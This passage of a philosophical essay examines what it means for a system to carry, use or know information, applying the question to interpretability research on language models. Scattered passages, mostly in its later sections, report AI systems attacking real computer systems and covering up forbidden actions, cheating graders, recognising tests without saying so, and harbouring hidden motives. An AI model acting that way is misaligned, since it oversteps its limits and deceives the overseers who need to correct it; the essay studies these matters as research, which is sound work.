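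Flint's counterexample to the fourth definition is a sailing ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline. The ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Since no action ever depends on the map, the test can't detect any knowledge, but someone who boarded the ship would have seen an accurate map taking shape. Flint also imagines the ship heading for a storm that is certain to destroy it, so the definition can't be saved by saying that the crew might have survived and used the map. The same problem arises for the vacuum cleaner, since its owner would want to know about its model of human psychology before the machine acted on it.

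### Does knowledge have to be used?

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the fourth definition, thinks we say the ship has knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to someone, even before we see anyone read them. Another comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* points out that Flint treats similar cases differently. Someone could board the ship and find an accurate map, or open the go-kart's hard drive and find accurate recordings. If possible use is enough for the map, it should be enough for the recordings. The comment suggests that the real difference is how much computation the user still has to do. A sailor can steer by the map at once, whereas a driver would first have to work out the track's shape from the sensor data.

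This criticism is right, and it suggests replacing actual use with readiness for use, as in MacKay's definition of information. The crew could steer by the map without any change to the map or to themselves. The creature can't use Q until someone connects Q to its muscles. For knowledge, at least, actual use is too strong a requirement. People know many things they never need to act on, such as the way to a fire exit in a building that never catches fire.

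But we need some limit on what counts as possible use, or even the rock will qualify. The commenter duck_master accepts that result. In a reply to Flint, duck_master defends mutual information as basically the right definition of knowledge about the world, and counts all four supposed counterexamples as knowledge. On this view, what an object knows depends on how finely we describe it. Described as a quantum object, the rock contains knowledge of human affairs, but described as an ordinary visible object, it contains only rougher facts, such as which chemicals it is made of. When another commenter asked how knowledge could ever be absent, duck_master answered that an object can lack knowledge of a particular fact if it has no relationship to it.

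Flint replied that the aim was to find out what an AI system could act on, and that the rock's traces aren't ready to be acted on. duck_master then defined actionable knowledge as requiring a representation simple enough for an agent to act on without much difficulty. A computer that stored only cryptographic hashes of what it observed would have knowledge but not actionable knowledge, because nobody could feasibly reverse the hashes. Flint doubted that simplicity was enough. Someone could record the moon's path over many nights by carving marks into a piece of wood. The marks are very simple, but people can't do with them what they can do with a textbook of Newtonian mechanics.

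Chloe Thompson tried to measure accessibility by the length of computer programs. If x is a fact, such as an object's location, and r is the state of some region, such as a map, the knowledge about x in r is

K(x) − K(x|r)

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that does so with r as input. By this measure, a dot that someone draws on a map at random contains knowledge if it happens to match the object's position. Thompson at first welcomed this, because it would let us judge whether an inscribed rock from space contains knowledge without knowing how the inscription got there. Thompson soon withdrew the proposal, because a short program can still take an impractically long time to run.

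Other commenters make knowledge relative to an agent. Chris Leong doubts that knowledge has a good definition that doesn't depend on a goal. For johnswentworth, information removes a constraint on what an agent can do. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them the same way. If someone gives the smith a piece of paper with a different symbol for each kind, the smith can treat them differently. A similar proposal followed the comment about the go-kart's recordings. It says that a map contains knowledge of the coast for a navigator to the extent that the navigator can adapt to the coast by looking only at the map. Ten thousand hours of video from passing ships would contain less knowledge for the navigator, who would have to watch it before acting on it.

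Flint agrees that knowledge exists with respect to a goal but resists making it entirely relative. Suppose an alien object is inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form that any intelligent species could decode. Flint thinks there must be some objective difference between this object and an ordinary rock. An agent-relative definition can account for such a difference, because it is an objective fact about possible users that a very wide range of agents could use the inscription and hardly any could use the traces in the rock.

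### Belief caused by information

Most of these proposals concern how easily a system could use what it contains, and have little to do with whether the system has the facts right. Philosophers have traditionally held that someone knows something only if it is true, they believe it and they have good reasons to believe it. These conditions don't seem to be enough. Someone who trusts the stopped watch described earlier has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but doesn't know the time. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963.

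Dretske's 1981 account drops the demand for reasons and defines knowledge as belief caused by information. It covers only perceptual knowledge of facts that could have been otherwise. Suppose you and a friend have agreed on a signal of three quick knocks, a pause and three more. The pattern carries the information that your friend has arrived. If the pattern makes you believe this, you know that your friend is there. If any knock would have convinced you, and someone else might have been knocking, you don't know it even if you are right. The knocks may also frighten a fly, but the information isn't what frightens it, because any knocks that loud would have had the same effect.

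This explains why the stopped watch doesn't provide knowledge, since its hands carry no information about the time. It also means that frogs, rats and dogs can know things without being able to give reasons. Someone gullible enough to believe you if you said there were three elephants in your backyard still knows they are there on seeing them, even though the same person would have formed the belief without that information.

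Information in Dretske's sense requires certainty. If Jimmy has an identical twin who might have come through the door instead, you can't know that Jimmy is home by seeing him come in. Suppes objected that scientists since the 18th century have learned to treat some measurement errors as irreducible, because they can't trace every error to a cause and remove it. If knowledge required certainty, it is hard to see how anyone could know something from a measurement with such errors.

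A more lenient view requires only that the belief come from a reliable process, one that usually produces true beliefs. Dretske's lottery example shows that reliability is not enough. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, someone who believes their ticket will lose is almost certain to be right, but they don't know it before the draw. They would have believed the same thing if they had held the winning ticket. In still air, by contrast, R would have pointed the other way if the food had been on the other side. This suggests that knowledge requires dependence on the particular occasion, whereas the use-based definition requires dependence only across many trials.

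Supposing that the creature's state R counts as a belief, how often the creature knows where the food is therefore depends on the theory of knowledge. R is information for it on all 100 trials, and is true on 90 of them. If knowledge is true belief from a process that is right 90% of the time, the creature knows on those 90. If knowledge requires R to depend on the food on that occasion, the creature knows on the 80 trials when the air is still. If the possibility of wind undermines R even when the air is still, as the twin undermines the sight of Jimmy, the creature never knows. If knowledge requires reasons that the creature could give, it also never knows.

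Dretske presents a similar choice in *Epistemology and Information*. A meter measures some quantity perfectly below 100 but erratically above it, and its users don't know about the fault. The meter correctly reads 84. If we consider only readings of 84, we would say that the users know the value, but if we consider every reading they would have trusted, we would say that they don't. Dretske thinks communication theory can express either answer but gives no basis for choosing between them.

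### Useful without being accurate

In another of Dretske's examples, eight employees draw lots to decide who will do an unpleasant job, and Herman is chosen. They send their employer a memo with his name on it. If memos always arrive intact, this one carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the choice. But suppose the messenger loses the memo, forgets the name and writes a new memo with one of the eight names picked at random, which happens to be "Herman". The employer gives Herman the job, as the group decided. The new memo is true and has served its purpose, but it carries 0 bits about the choice and the employer doesn't know who was chosen.

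The names on such memos don't depend on the choice, so the use-based definition correctly implies that the memo isn't information about the choice. The creature's lucky successes are a harder case for anyone who equates information with knowledge. On the ten or so windy trials when R is right by chance, R is both information and true, so adding truth to the definition is not enough for knowledge.

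Philosophers have tried to define this kind of luck by considering what else could have happened. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, Mark Heller counts a true belief as lucky if it is false in at least one possible situation that is relevant in the context. Duncan Pritchard counts it as lucky if it is false in most of the nearby situations in which the person forms it in the same way. The employer's belief is lucky on both definitions, because a random name would have been wrong seven times in eight. In the wind, R would have been wrong only half the time, so the creature's success is lucky on Heller's definition but not quite on Pritchard's, which seems too lenient in this case.

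A system can also do better by being wrong more often. Consider two hypothetical birds, each of which dives for cover when an internal state signals a hawk. A hawk is near in ten of 1,000 moments. The nervous bird dives in all ten and in 90 others. The calm bird dives in eight of the ten and in two others. The nervous bird's state is correct 91% of the time and the calm bird's 99.6%. The calm bird's state also carries more mutual information about hawks, 0.053 bits compared with 0.034. But if a needless dive uses one unit of energy and a missed hawk does as much harm as losing 100 units, the nervous bird loses 90 units and the calm bird loses the equivalent of 202.

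Both birds have information about hawks on the use-based definition, and the nervous bird's information serves it better. But nine in ten of its alarms are false, so it is doubtful that the bird knows a hawk is there when one is. If we say the alarm means only that a hawk might be near, it is accurate every time, but then the bird knows only about a risk. Its silence is a better candidate for knowledge and meets even Dretske's standard of certainty, because in these 1,000 moments there is never a hawk when the state is inactive.

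### Knowledge in a system and knowledge for it

Even a true and reliable state may be available to only one part of a system. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguished information in a mind from knowledge available to the rest of that mind. A child who has just learned a piano piece can often play it only from the beginning. The order of the notes is in the child's brain only as part of a routine for playing them. With further practice, the child can start in the middle or vary the tune. To explain such changes, Karmiloff-Smith proposed that the mind redescribes the contents of its routines in forms its other parts can use, and eventually in forms the child can put into words.

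Axel Cleeremans, a psychologist who studies learning and consciousness, similarly distinguishes knowledge in a system from knowledge for the system. The second requires the system to learn to represent its own internal states, which is a higher standard than the use-based definition sets for information to be "for" a system. R meets the use-based definition, so it is information for the creature. But it only steers the creature's muscles, so on Cleeremans's view it would be knowledge in the creature and not for it.

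Dretske describes a related gap within human perception. You glance around a room with 28 people in plain view. Your experience contains the information that there are 28, but you didn't count them, so you don't believe it and can only guess. A belief forms when the brain extracts one piece of information from the experience and discards the rest. By this standard, decoding a fact from someone's visual system doesn't show that the person knows it. Similarly, some patients have an intact map of the visual field in V1 but can't use it to judge where objects are.

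We should therefore be careful about saying that a neuron knows something. A neuron in area MT helps a monkey judge which way dots are moving, and the monkey gets a drink for a correct choice. The neuron makes no choice and gains nothing from a correct one, so its firing is information about the dots for the monkey, not for the neuron. As a living cell, the neuron may still have information about its own energy supply if it responds to a shortage in a way that keeps it alive.

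The same applies to a brain area. Area MT contains neurons that respond to one another, so unlike a single neuron it can process signals about motion internally. But the goal is still the monkey's. "MT represents motion" is a reasonable summary of the evidence if it means that the monkey's brain uses activity in MT to judge motion. Experiments that stimulate or damage MT can't support the further claim that MT knows which way the dots are moving.

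An animal is a better candidate for knowledge, because it has goals of its own and can use the same information for several of them. The flexible creature described earlier uses R differently depending on its needs, so it seems natural to say that it knows where the food is, provided that R is right and not just by luck. The original creature can only turn left or right, so saying that it knows where the food is adds little to saying that it uses R to find it. A trained monkey might be anywhere between the two. If it could use the direction of the dots for a new purpose without further training, such as reaching for a moving piece of fruit, that would be much better evidence that it knew the direction than its trained eye movements alone.

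## What artificial neural networks carry, use and know

Researchers can more easily find out whether an artificial neural network can put old information to a new use than whether a monkey can, because they can record and change any of the network's internal states. Most of this research concerns language models, which developers first train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. For each token, every layer of the model updates a long list of numbers called activations, and the model converts the last layer's list into a probability for each possible next token. A pattern of activations can be a vehicle, just as a pattern of neural firing can.

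### What a probe can establish

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations vary with the tense of a sentence. We give the model thousands of sentences, save the activations h from one layer, and label each sentence as past or not. We then fit a probe, usually one that only adds up weighted activations:

p(past | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Fitting the probe adjusts the weights w and the constant b but leaves the model unchanged. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, the activations depend on tense in a format that a simple reader could use.

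Neuroscientists decode brain recordings in the same way, and in both cases the researcher has added the decoder that reads the information. A complex probe may even learn much of the task itself. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, it is probably memorising words, and its success is weak evidence about the model.

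A probe that passes this check still shows only that someone can read the variable out. A probe on the creature's idle state Q would always be right, while a probe on R would be right only nine times in ten.

### Othello-GPT

Researchers test for use by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match. A small model called Othello-GPT became the standard example. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter squares all over the board.

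In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained the model on about 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model had to predict the next one. It received no rules and no picture of the board. It had eight layers, with 512 activations per move in each. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because the researchers also retrained the model without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, and its predictions on those games were illegal only 0.02% of the time.

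Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, but probes with one extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, the more complex probes were wrong about a quarter of the time, so the probes alone did not account for the low error rate.

To intervene, the researchers adjusted the activations mid-game until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the model's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game could produce. The activations therefore depend on the board, and the model uses them to predict moves.

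Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found later in 2023 that linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong variable. The model predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes for this variable were more than 99% accurate. To work out whether a disc is black or white, a reader has to combine ownership with whose turn it is. A weighted sum of signals can't do that, for the same reason that the creature's motor neuron couldn't compute whether cells A and B matched. A poor probe result is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information.

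The moves in the training games were random, so the model learned to predict legal moves, not winning ones. If its goal is to predict legal moves, its states are information about the board. The model would be nearly useless to someone who wanted to win at Othello.

### Changing a concept in a language model

Researchers knew which variables to look for in Othello because the game has exact rules, but in ordinary text they often have to discover them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The pattern was active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages, or showed it in pictures, and it reached its strongest activation only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the pattern's activation at ten times its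 normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

This shows that the pattern can control the model's output. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so the experiment is poor evidence about what the pattern does at ordinary strength.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, made more precise changes, mostly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first calculated how a small change to the activations h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, for the current token t and every later token t′:

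J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], averaged over t, t′ ≥ t and 1,000 texts

They used this average to find a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later. To replace one concept with another, they measured how far the activations lay along each of the two words' directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged.

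In one trial, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

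Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly, to test whether the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8". Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than exchanging the answers did, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number.

They also built probes for the unspoken concepts the usual way, by averaging activations, and split each probe into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and this fell to 6% when they held the word directions fixed. Most of what the probe picked up therefore contributed little to the answer.

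Another of their experiments shows the difference between dependence and use even more clearly. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the direction for "Spanish" was active whatever the model had to do next. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. The swap had almost no effect when the model had to continue the passage or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The results were the same across eight passages. So the same pattern can be information for the model in one task and unused, like Q, in another. The model still had information about the language when it continued the passage, since it wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have used other patterns.

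Some patterns in the model also have several uses, as R did in the flexible creature, but the evidence doesn't support saying this of all its concepts. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern for France with the one for China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to fit China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The method worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

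### Criteria for representation and belief

Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that an internal state of a language model represents a property if the state carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Researchers can test these three criteria by training a probe, by removing the information to see whether the model's performance drops, and by making the state indicate a different property to see whether its output changes to match. The "spider" pattern does well on all three, because after the exchange the model answers as if the question were about an ant.

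Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state R of a system to represent a feature z:

- R carries information about z, in the sense of mutual information.
- The system can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt.
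- R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

Exploiting the information means using R in a way that suits its content. Someone who can use a map only to soak up spilled milk isn't exploiting what it shows about the streets.

Yetman deliberately does not require the use to be successful. A person who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost as reliably as someone else gets home, and Yetman thinks it odd to say that only one of them has a map. The argument is persuasive for maps partly because people make them for finding their way and usually succeed with them. It is less persuasive for a creature that has always used R to move away from its food. Whether success is required should rarely matter for trained networks, because training tends to remove patterns that reliably make the output worse.

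Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set a higher standard because they are interested in belief. They want a pattern that distinguishes the sentences a model takes to be true from those it takes to be false. The pattern should be accurate about facts the model could be expected to have learned. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true, and uniform, so that it works for geography as well as for chemistry. The model also has to use it. In an earlier study, they tested probes that seemed to separate true statements from false ones, and many failed when the statements contained "not". Those probes had probably detected something that was only correlated with truth in the sentences used to train them.

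Harding's criteria are the closest to the use-based definition. Harding's information and use criteria correspond to the definition's dependence and use conditions. Harding also requires that error be possible, which takes a standard of correctness, and the definition tries to get that standard from a goal. Yetman's conditions cover dependence and use but replace the goal with robust behaviour. Of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, only use matches the definition directly. Their accuracy criterion is stricter than dependence, and the definition doesn't require anything like coherence or uniformity, since R can be information for the creature without any connection to its other states. A model could therefore have information about spiders without having beliefs about them. To have knowledge about spiders, it would need beliefs about them that are true, and not just by luck.

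### Where a model's goals come from

A goal could come from training. After each prediction, the training algorithm works out how much each connection in the network contributed to the error and adjusts that connection slightly to reduce it. Patterns therefore become established because they improve prediction. Beckmann and Queloz report that the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière regard this as selection through learning, which gives internal states functions. If a pattern's function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, it is in error when it activates for another bridge.

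Training adjusts a single network, whereas evolution selects among many organisms. This difference doesn't seem important, because Dretske's young creature also acquires functions when learning strengthens its connections. A language model's history is also much better documented than a frog's.

Training may select for a goal other than the one we have in mind. If people often repeat a mistake in writing, a model will predict their text better by repeating it too. Developers usually train models further on ratings of their answers or on tasks with checkable results, which changes what counts as success. A single model's states may therefore have functions from several stages of training, and those functions may conflict.

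The goals might instead belong to designers and users. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, points out that a symbol represents something for someone, and asks whether a thermometer itself represents the temperature or does so only for the people who made it. If only people have the relevant goals, a model's activations are information for its users, as tree rings are for a forester. This fits a model that only translates documents. But it ignores that the model, unlike a tree, has later layers that respond to the "spider" pattern whether or not anyone reads the answer. Designers could supply the goal while the use remains inside the model. The same activations would then succeed for a user who wanted convincing lies and fail for one who wanted the truth.

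The model might also pursue goals as an agent. This seems most plausible when it works through a long task, choosing actions and adjusting to their results. Lindsey (2026) mentions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not supposed to take. The designers' goals don't explain such behaviour well. Explaining it by a goal the model pursues could help predict what the model will do next, but more than one goal usually fits the same behaviour, as McGregor and colleagues showed for systems in general.

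Interventions can narrow down what a network represents. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to repeat the choice or switch. Its activations contained a pattern for repeating or for switching, and swapping the two patterns reversed its choice. This is good evidence that the model represented a strategy. It doesn't show that the model wanted to be happy, since the instructions had set up the task.

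Unlike a bacterium, a language model also doesn't have to keep itself going, and a wrong answer about spiders won't make it decay. Training is therefore the best basis for saying that most of its internal states are information for the model itself. The model's goals are a useful further basis where its behaviour departs from what its designers intended, and training may well have produced those goals too. If a model cheats on a task and the grader doesn't notice, it meets the standard that training rewarded but not the one its designers intended.

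### Can training on text connect a model to the world?

Yetman's conditions leave open whether a language model represents the world or only features of text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable, learns the patterns in two islanders' messages and begins to reply in place of one of them. They expected it to fail when the other islander, facing a bear, asked how to make a weapon out of sticks. Language models now answer questions like this easily, so the example no longer works as a prediction about behaviour. A critic can still argue that giving a good answer doesn't make any of the model's states about bears.

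In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière reply by separating reference, or what a state is about, from questions about bodies and senses. A state can refer to something in the world if it has the right causal and informational relation to that thing and the function of carrying information about it.

Text can supply the relation because people who have seen spiders write about them. If spiders had six legs, people would have written that, and the model would presumably answer 6. This is dependence of the general kind, since the model won't respond if spiders change after its training has finished. (A model that can look things up might.)

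The function is harder to establish because the first stage of training rewards only the prediction of text. Mollo and Millière argue that representing the world behind the text is sometimes the best way to predict it, at least in limited domains. Othello-GPT is an example, since it predicted lists of moves by representing the board. They also argue that training on people's judgements can give a network's states functions that involve the world, for instance when people reward accurate answers. On their view, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

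The argument seems right for tasks where something other than opinion determines the reward, such as whether a program runs. It is less clear when people rate answers they can't check, because training might favour states that track the facts or states that track what the raters believe. The raters' beliefs usually match the facts, just as the small dark specks a frog sees are usually flies, but the two differ when a rater is mistaken.

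### Signs of understanding

Even if a model's states are about the world, we might hesitate to say it understands anything. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to involve grasping connections, and distinguish three levels. At the conceptual level, a model connects different descriptions of one thing, as with the Golden Gate Bridge pattern. At the next level, it connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. At the highest level, it finds a principle that unifies many facts.

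Their evidence for the highest level includes "grokking". In some experiments, a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones for a long time, then abruptly starts getting them right. The network usually becomes simpler at the same time, as if a compact procedure had replaced a long list of examples. This is hard to explain if networks only store and match surface patterns.

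But Beckmann and Queloz also stress that such procedures exist alongside memorised passages and crude rules of thumb in the same model. So it is better to ask which mechanism produced a particular answer than whether language models understand in general. The same goes for knowledge. If a model can use a true fact about France in several ways, and learned it from reliable texts, it seems reasonable to say the model knows it. A correct answer alone is not enough to show this, because it could come from a rule of thumb that happened to work.

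### Do models have information about their own states?

A model could also have information about its own internal states, which would bring it closer to what Cleeremans calls knowledge for the system. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes how Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, began to test this in 2025 by injecting "thoughts" into language models. Injection gives the researcher a known internal state to compare with the model's report. The comparison is needed because a model could answer by imitating the many human descriptions of thinking it has read. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found that models could sometimes notice and name an injected concept, but that the ability was very unreliable.

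Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. To get a pattern for a concept c, they subtracted the activations for neutral text from the activations for text about c. They then added a multiple of the result to the model's activations:

h′ = h + α(a_c − a_baseline)

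Qwen and Llama were told that a thought might be injected, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Across 821 concepts, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections and Llama up to 31.7%, depending on the layer. Neither model reported an injection in the 80 trials without one. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple".

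The yes-or-no answer can therefore carry a fair amount of information about whether an injection occurred. If half of all trials had an injection, and Qwen detected 53.9% of them with no false alarms, its answer would carry about 0.34 of a possible 1 bit. The wrong guesses carry little information about which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then make up what it was, which resembles a well-known account of human introspection.

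The controls give reason for caution even about detection. At one setting, an injection led Qwen to report 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At only some layers did it report an injection in itself clearly more often than it made any of these false reports.

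*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found that a smaller Qwen model denied in its output that a concept had been injected, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection. After the model had read an accurate explanation of how introspection could work in AI, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The mutual information between nine injected concepts and the ones it recovered rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts. The increase is more than generic noise would produce, but injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to mention it, even if the model has not recognised an injection.

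The same problem affects the injection tests by Gurnee and colleagues, in which Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept in most trials. The researchers injected word directions, which by construction make the model more likely to say the corresponding word. In the tests' favour, the model said the word only where its answer required it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection should be impossible to pass using only the model's input, and that passing should require the model to represent its own representations. They re-examined two kinds of experiment and found that neither established introspection. When models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, classifiers that saw only the input did as well. When models had to detect tampering with their activations, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the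 input. A general sensitivity to anything unusual could explain this.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models in December and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller reasonably thinks that other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection, and that researchers with access to the most capable models now have to show that theirs are different. The models respond to some changes in their internal states. If responding helps with the task, they have some information about themselves on the use-based definition, but this falls far short of reliable knowledge of what they are thinking.

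### Translating activations into text

Researchers don't have to rely on a model's own reports. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two more copies of the model. The first copy receives activations and writes a text about them, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, then read the text that the first copy writes.

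Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these translations often refer to being tested when the model's output does not. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, 16% of the translations did so, although the model never mentioned a test. So did 26% for problems from a standard programming benchmark and fewer than 1% for ordinary conversations. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden motive and asked an auditor to find it without seeing the training data that produced it. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% with other tools.

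The translations can be wrong. According to one, the input contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. Researchers can catch such mistakes by checking the input, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning so directly. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every list of activations. Even so, methods that inspect activations directly are becoming more important. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers may catch fewer problems if they read only what a model writes.

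A more basic limit is that training rewards a text for preserving what is in the activations, not for identifying what the model does with them. The method would therefore translate an idle pattern like Q as readily as one that drives the answer. A translation that mentions a test is evidence that the activations carry information about being tested, but researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the model behaves better because of that information. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing their word directions for concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" from the activations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

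### Does a digital state represent anything by itself?

A computer can store the pattern 01000001, which one program reads as the number 65 and another as the letter A. One might conclude that digital states represent nothing until someone interprets them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this idea, that conscious representation requires downstream interpretation, among 14 challenges to the possibility of conscious digital systems. The paper places it at the level of algorithms, between objections about which inputs lead to which outputs and objections about physical materials.

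The argument depends on what does the interpreting. If the interpreter is a later part of the same system, the point is already part of the use-based definition. R directs the creature towards food only because of how the creature's muscles respond to R. Similarly, an activation pattern affects a model's answer only through later layers. Those layers are physical parts of the running system, and what they do with the pattern doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

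The objection is much stronger if the interpreter has to be a person, since a model's activations would then be information only for its users. The experiments are evidence that the use condition doesn't require a person, because the model's own processing led from "spider" to "8" without anyone having to read the pattern in between. People may still have to supply the goal, if training and the model's own activity can't.

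Relying on an interpreter to explain consciousness might be a problem even if the interpreter is inside the system. Campero and colleagues call a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to feel a scraped knee. Someone might reasonably think that a feeling exists when it occurs, regardless of later processing. It would then be strange if a state became a feeling only because of what a later part of the system did with it. This is a difficulty for theories that explain experience by representation, but not for the claim that a model has information.

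None of the three conditions mentions experience. A flytrap meets them in a limited way, and we can establish this without deciding whether it feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues found that some of a model's patterns are available for report and for many kinds of reasoning, which philosophers call access consciousness, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences. They compare the model with global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes, and note that the model lacks the brain's recurrent loops and clearly separate processors. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the findings in terms of that theory. For someone who accepts the theory, evidence about how a model broadcasts information bears directly on whether the model is conscious, but someone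 who thinks that experience requires a living body could accept all the same evidence about spiders and ants and still deny that the model feels anything.
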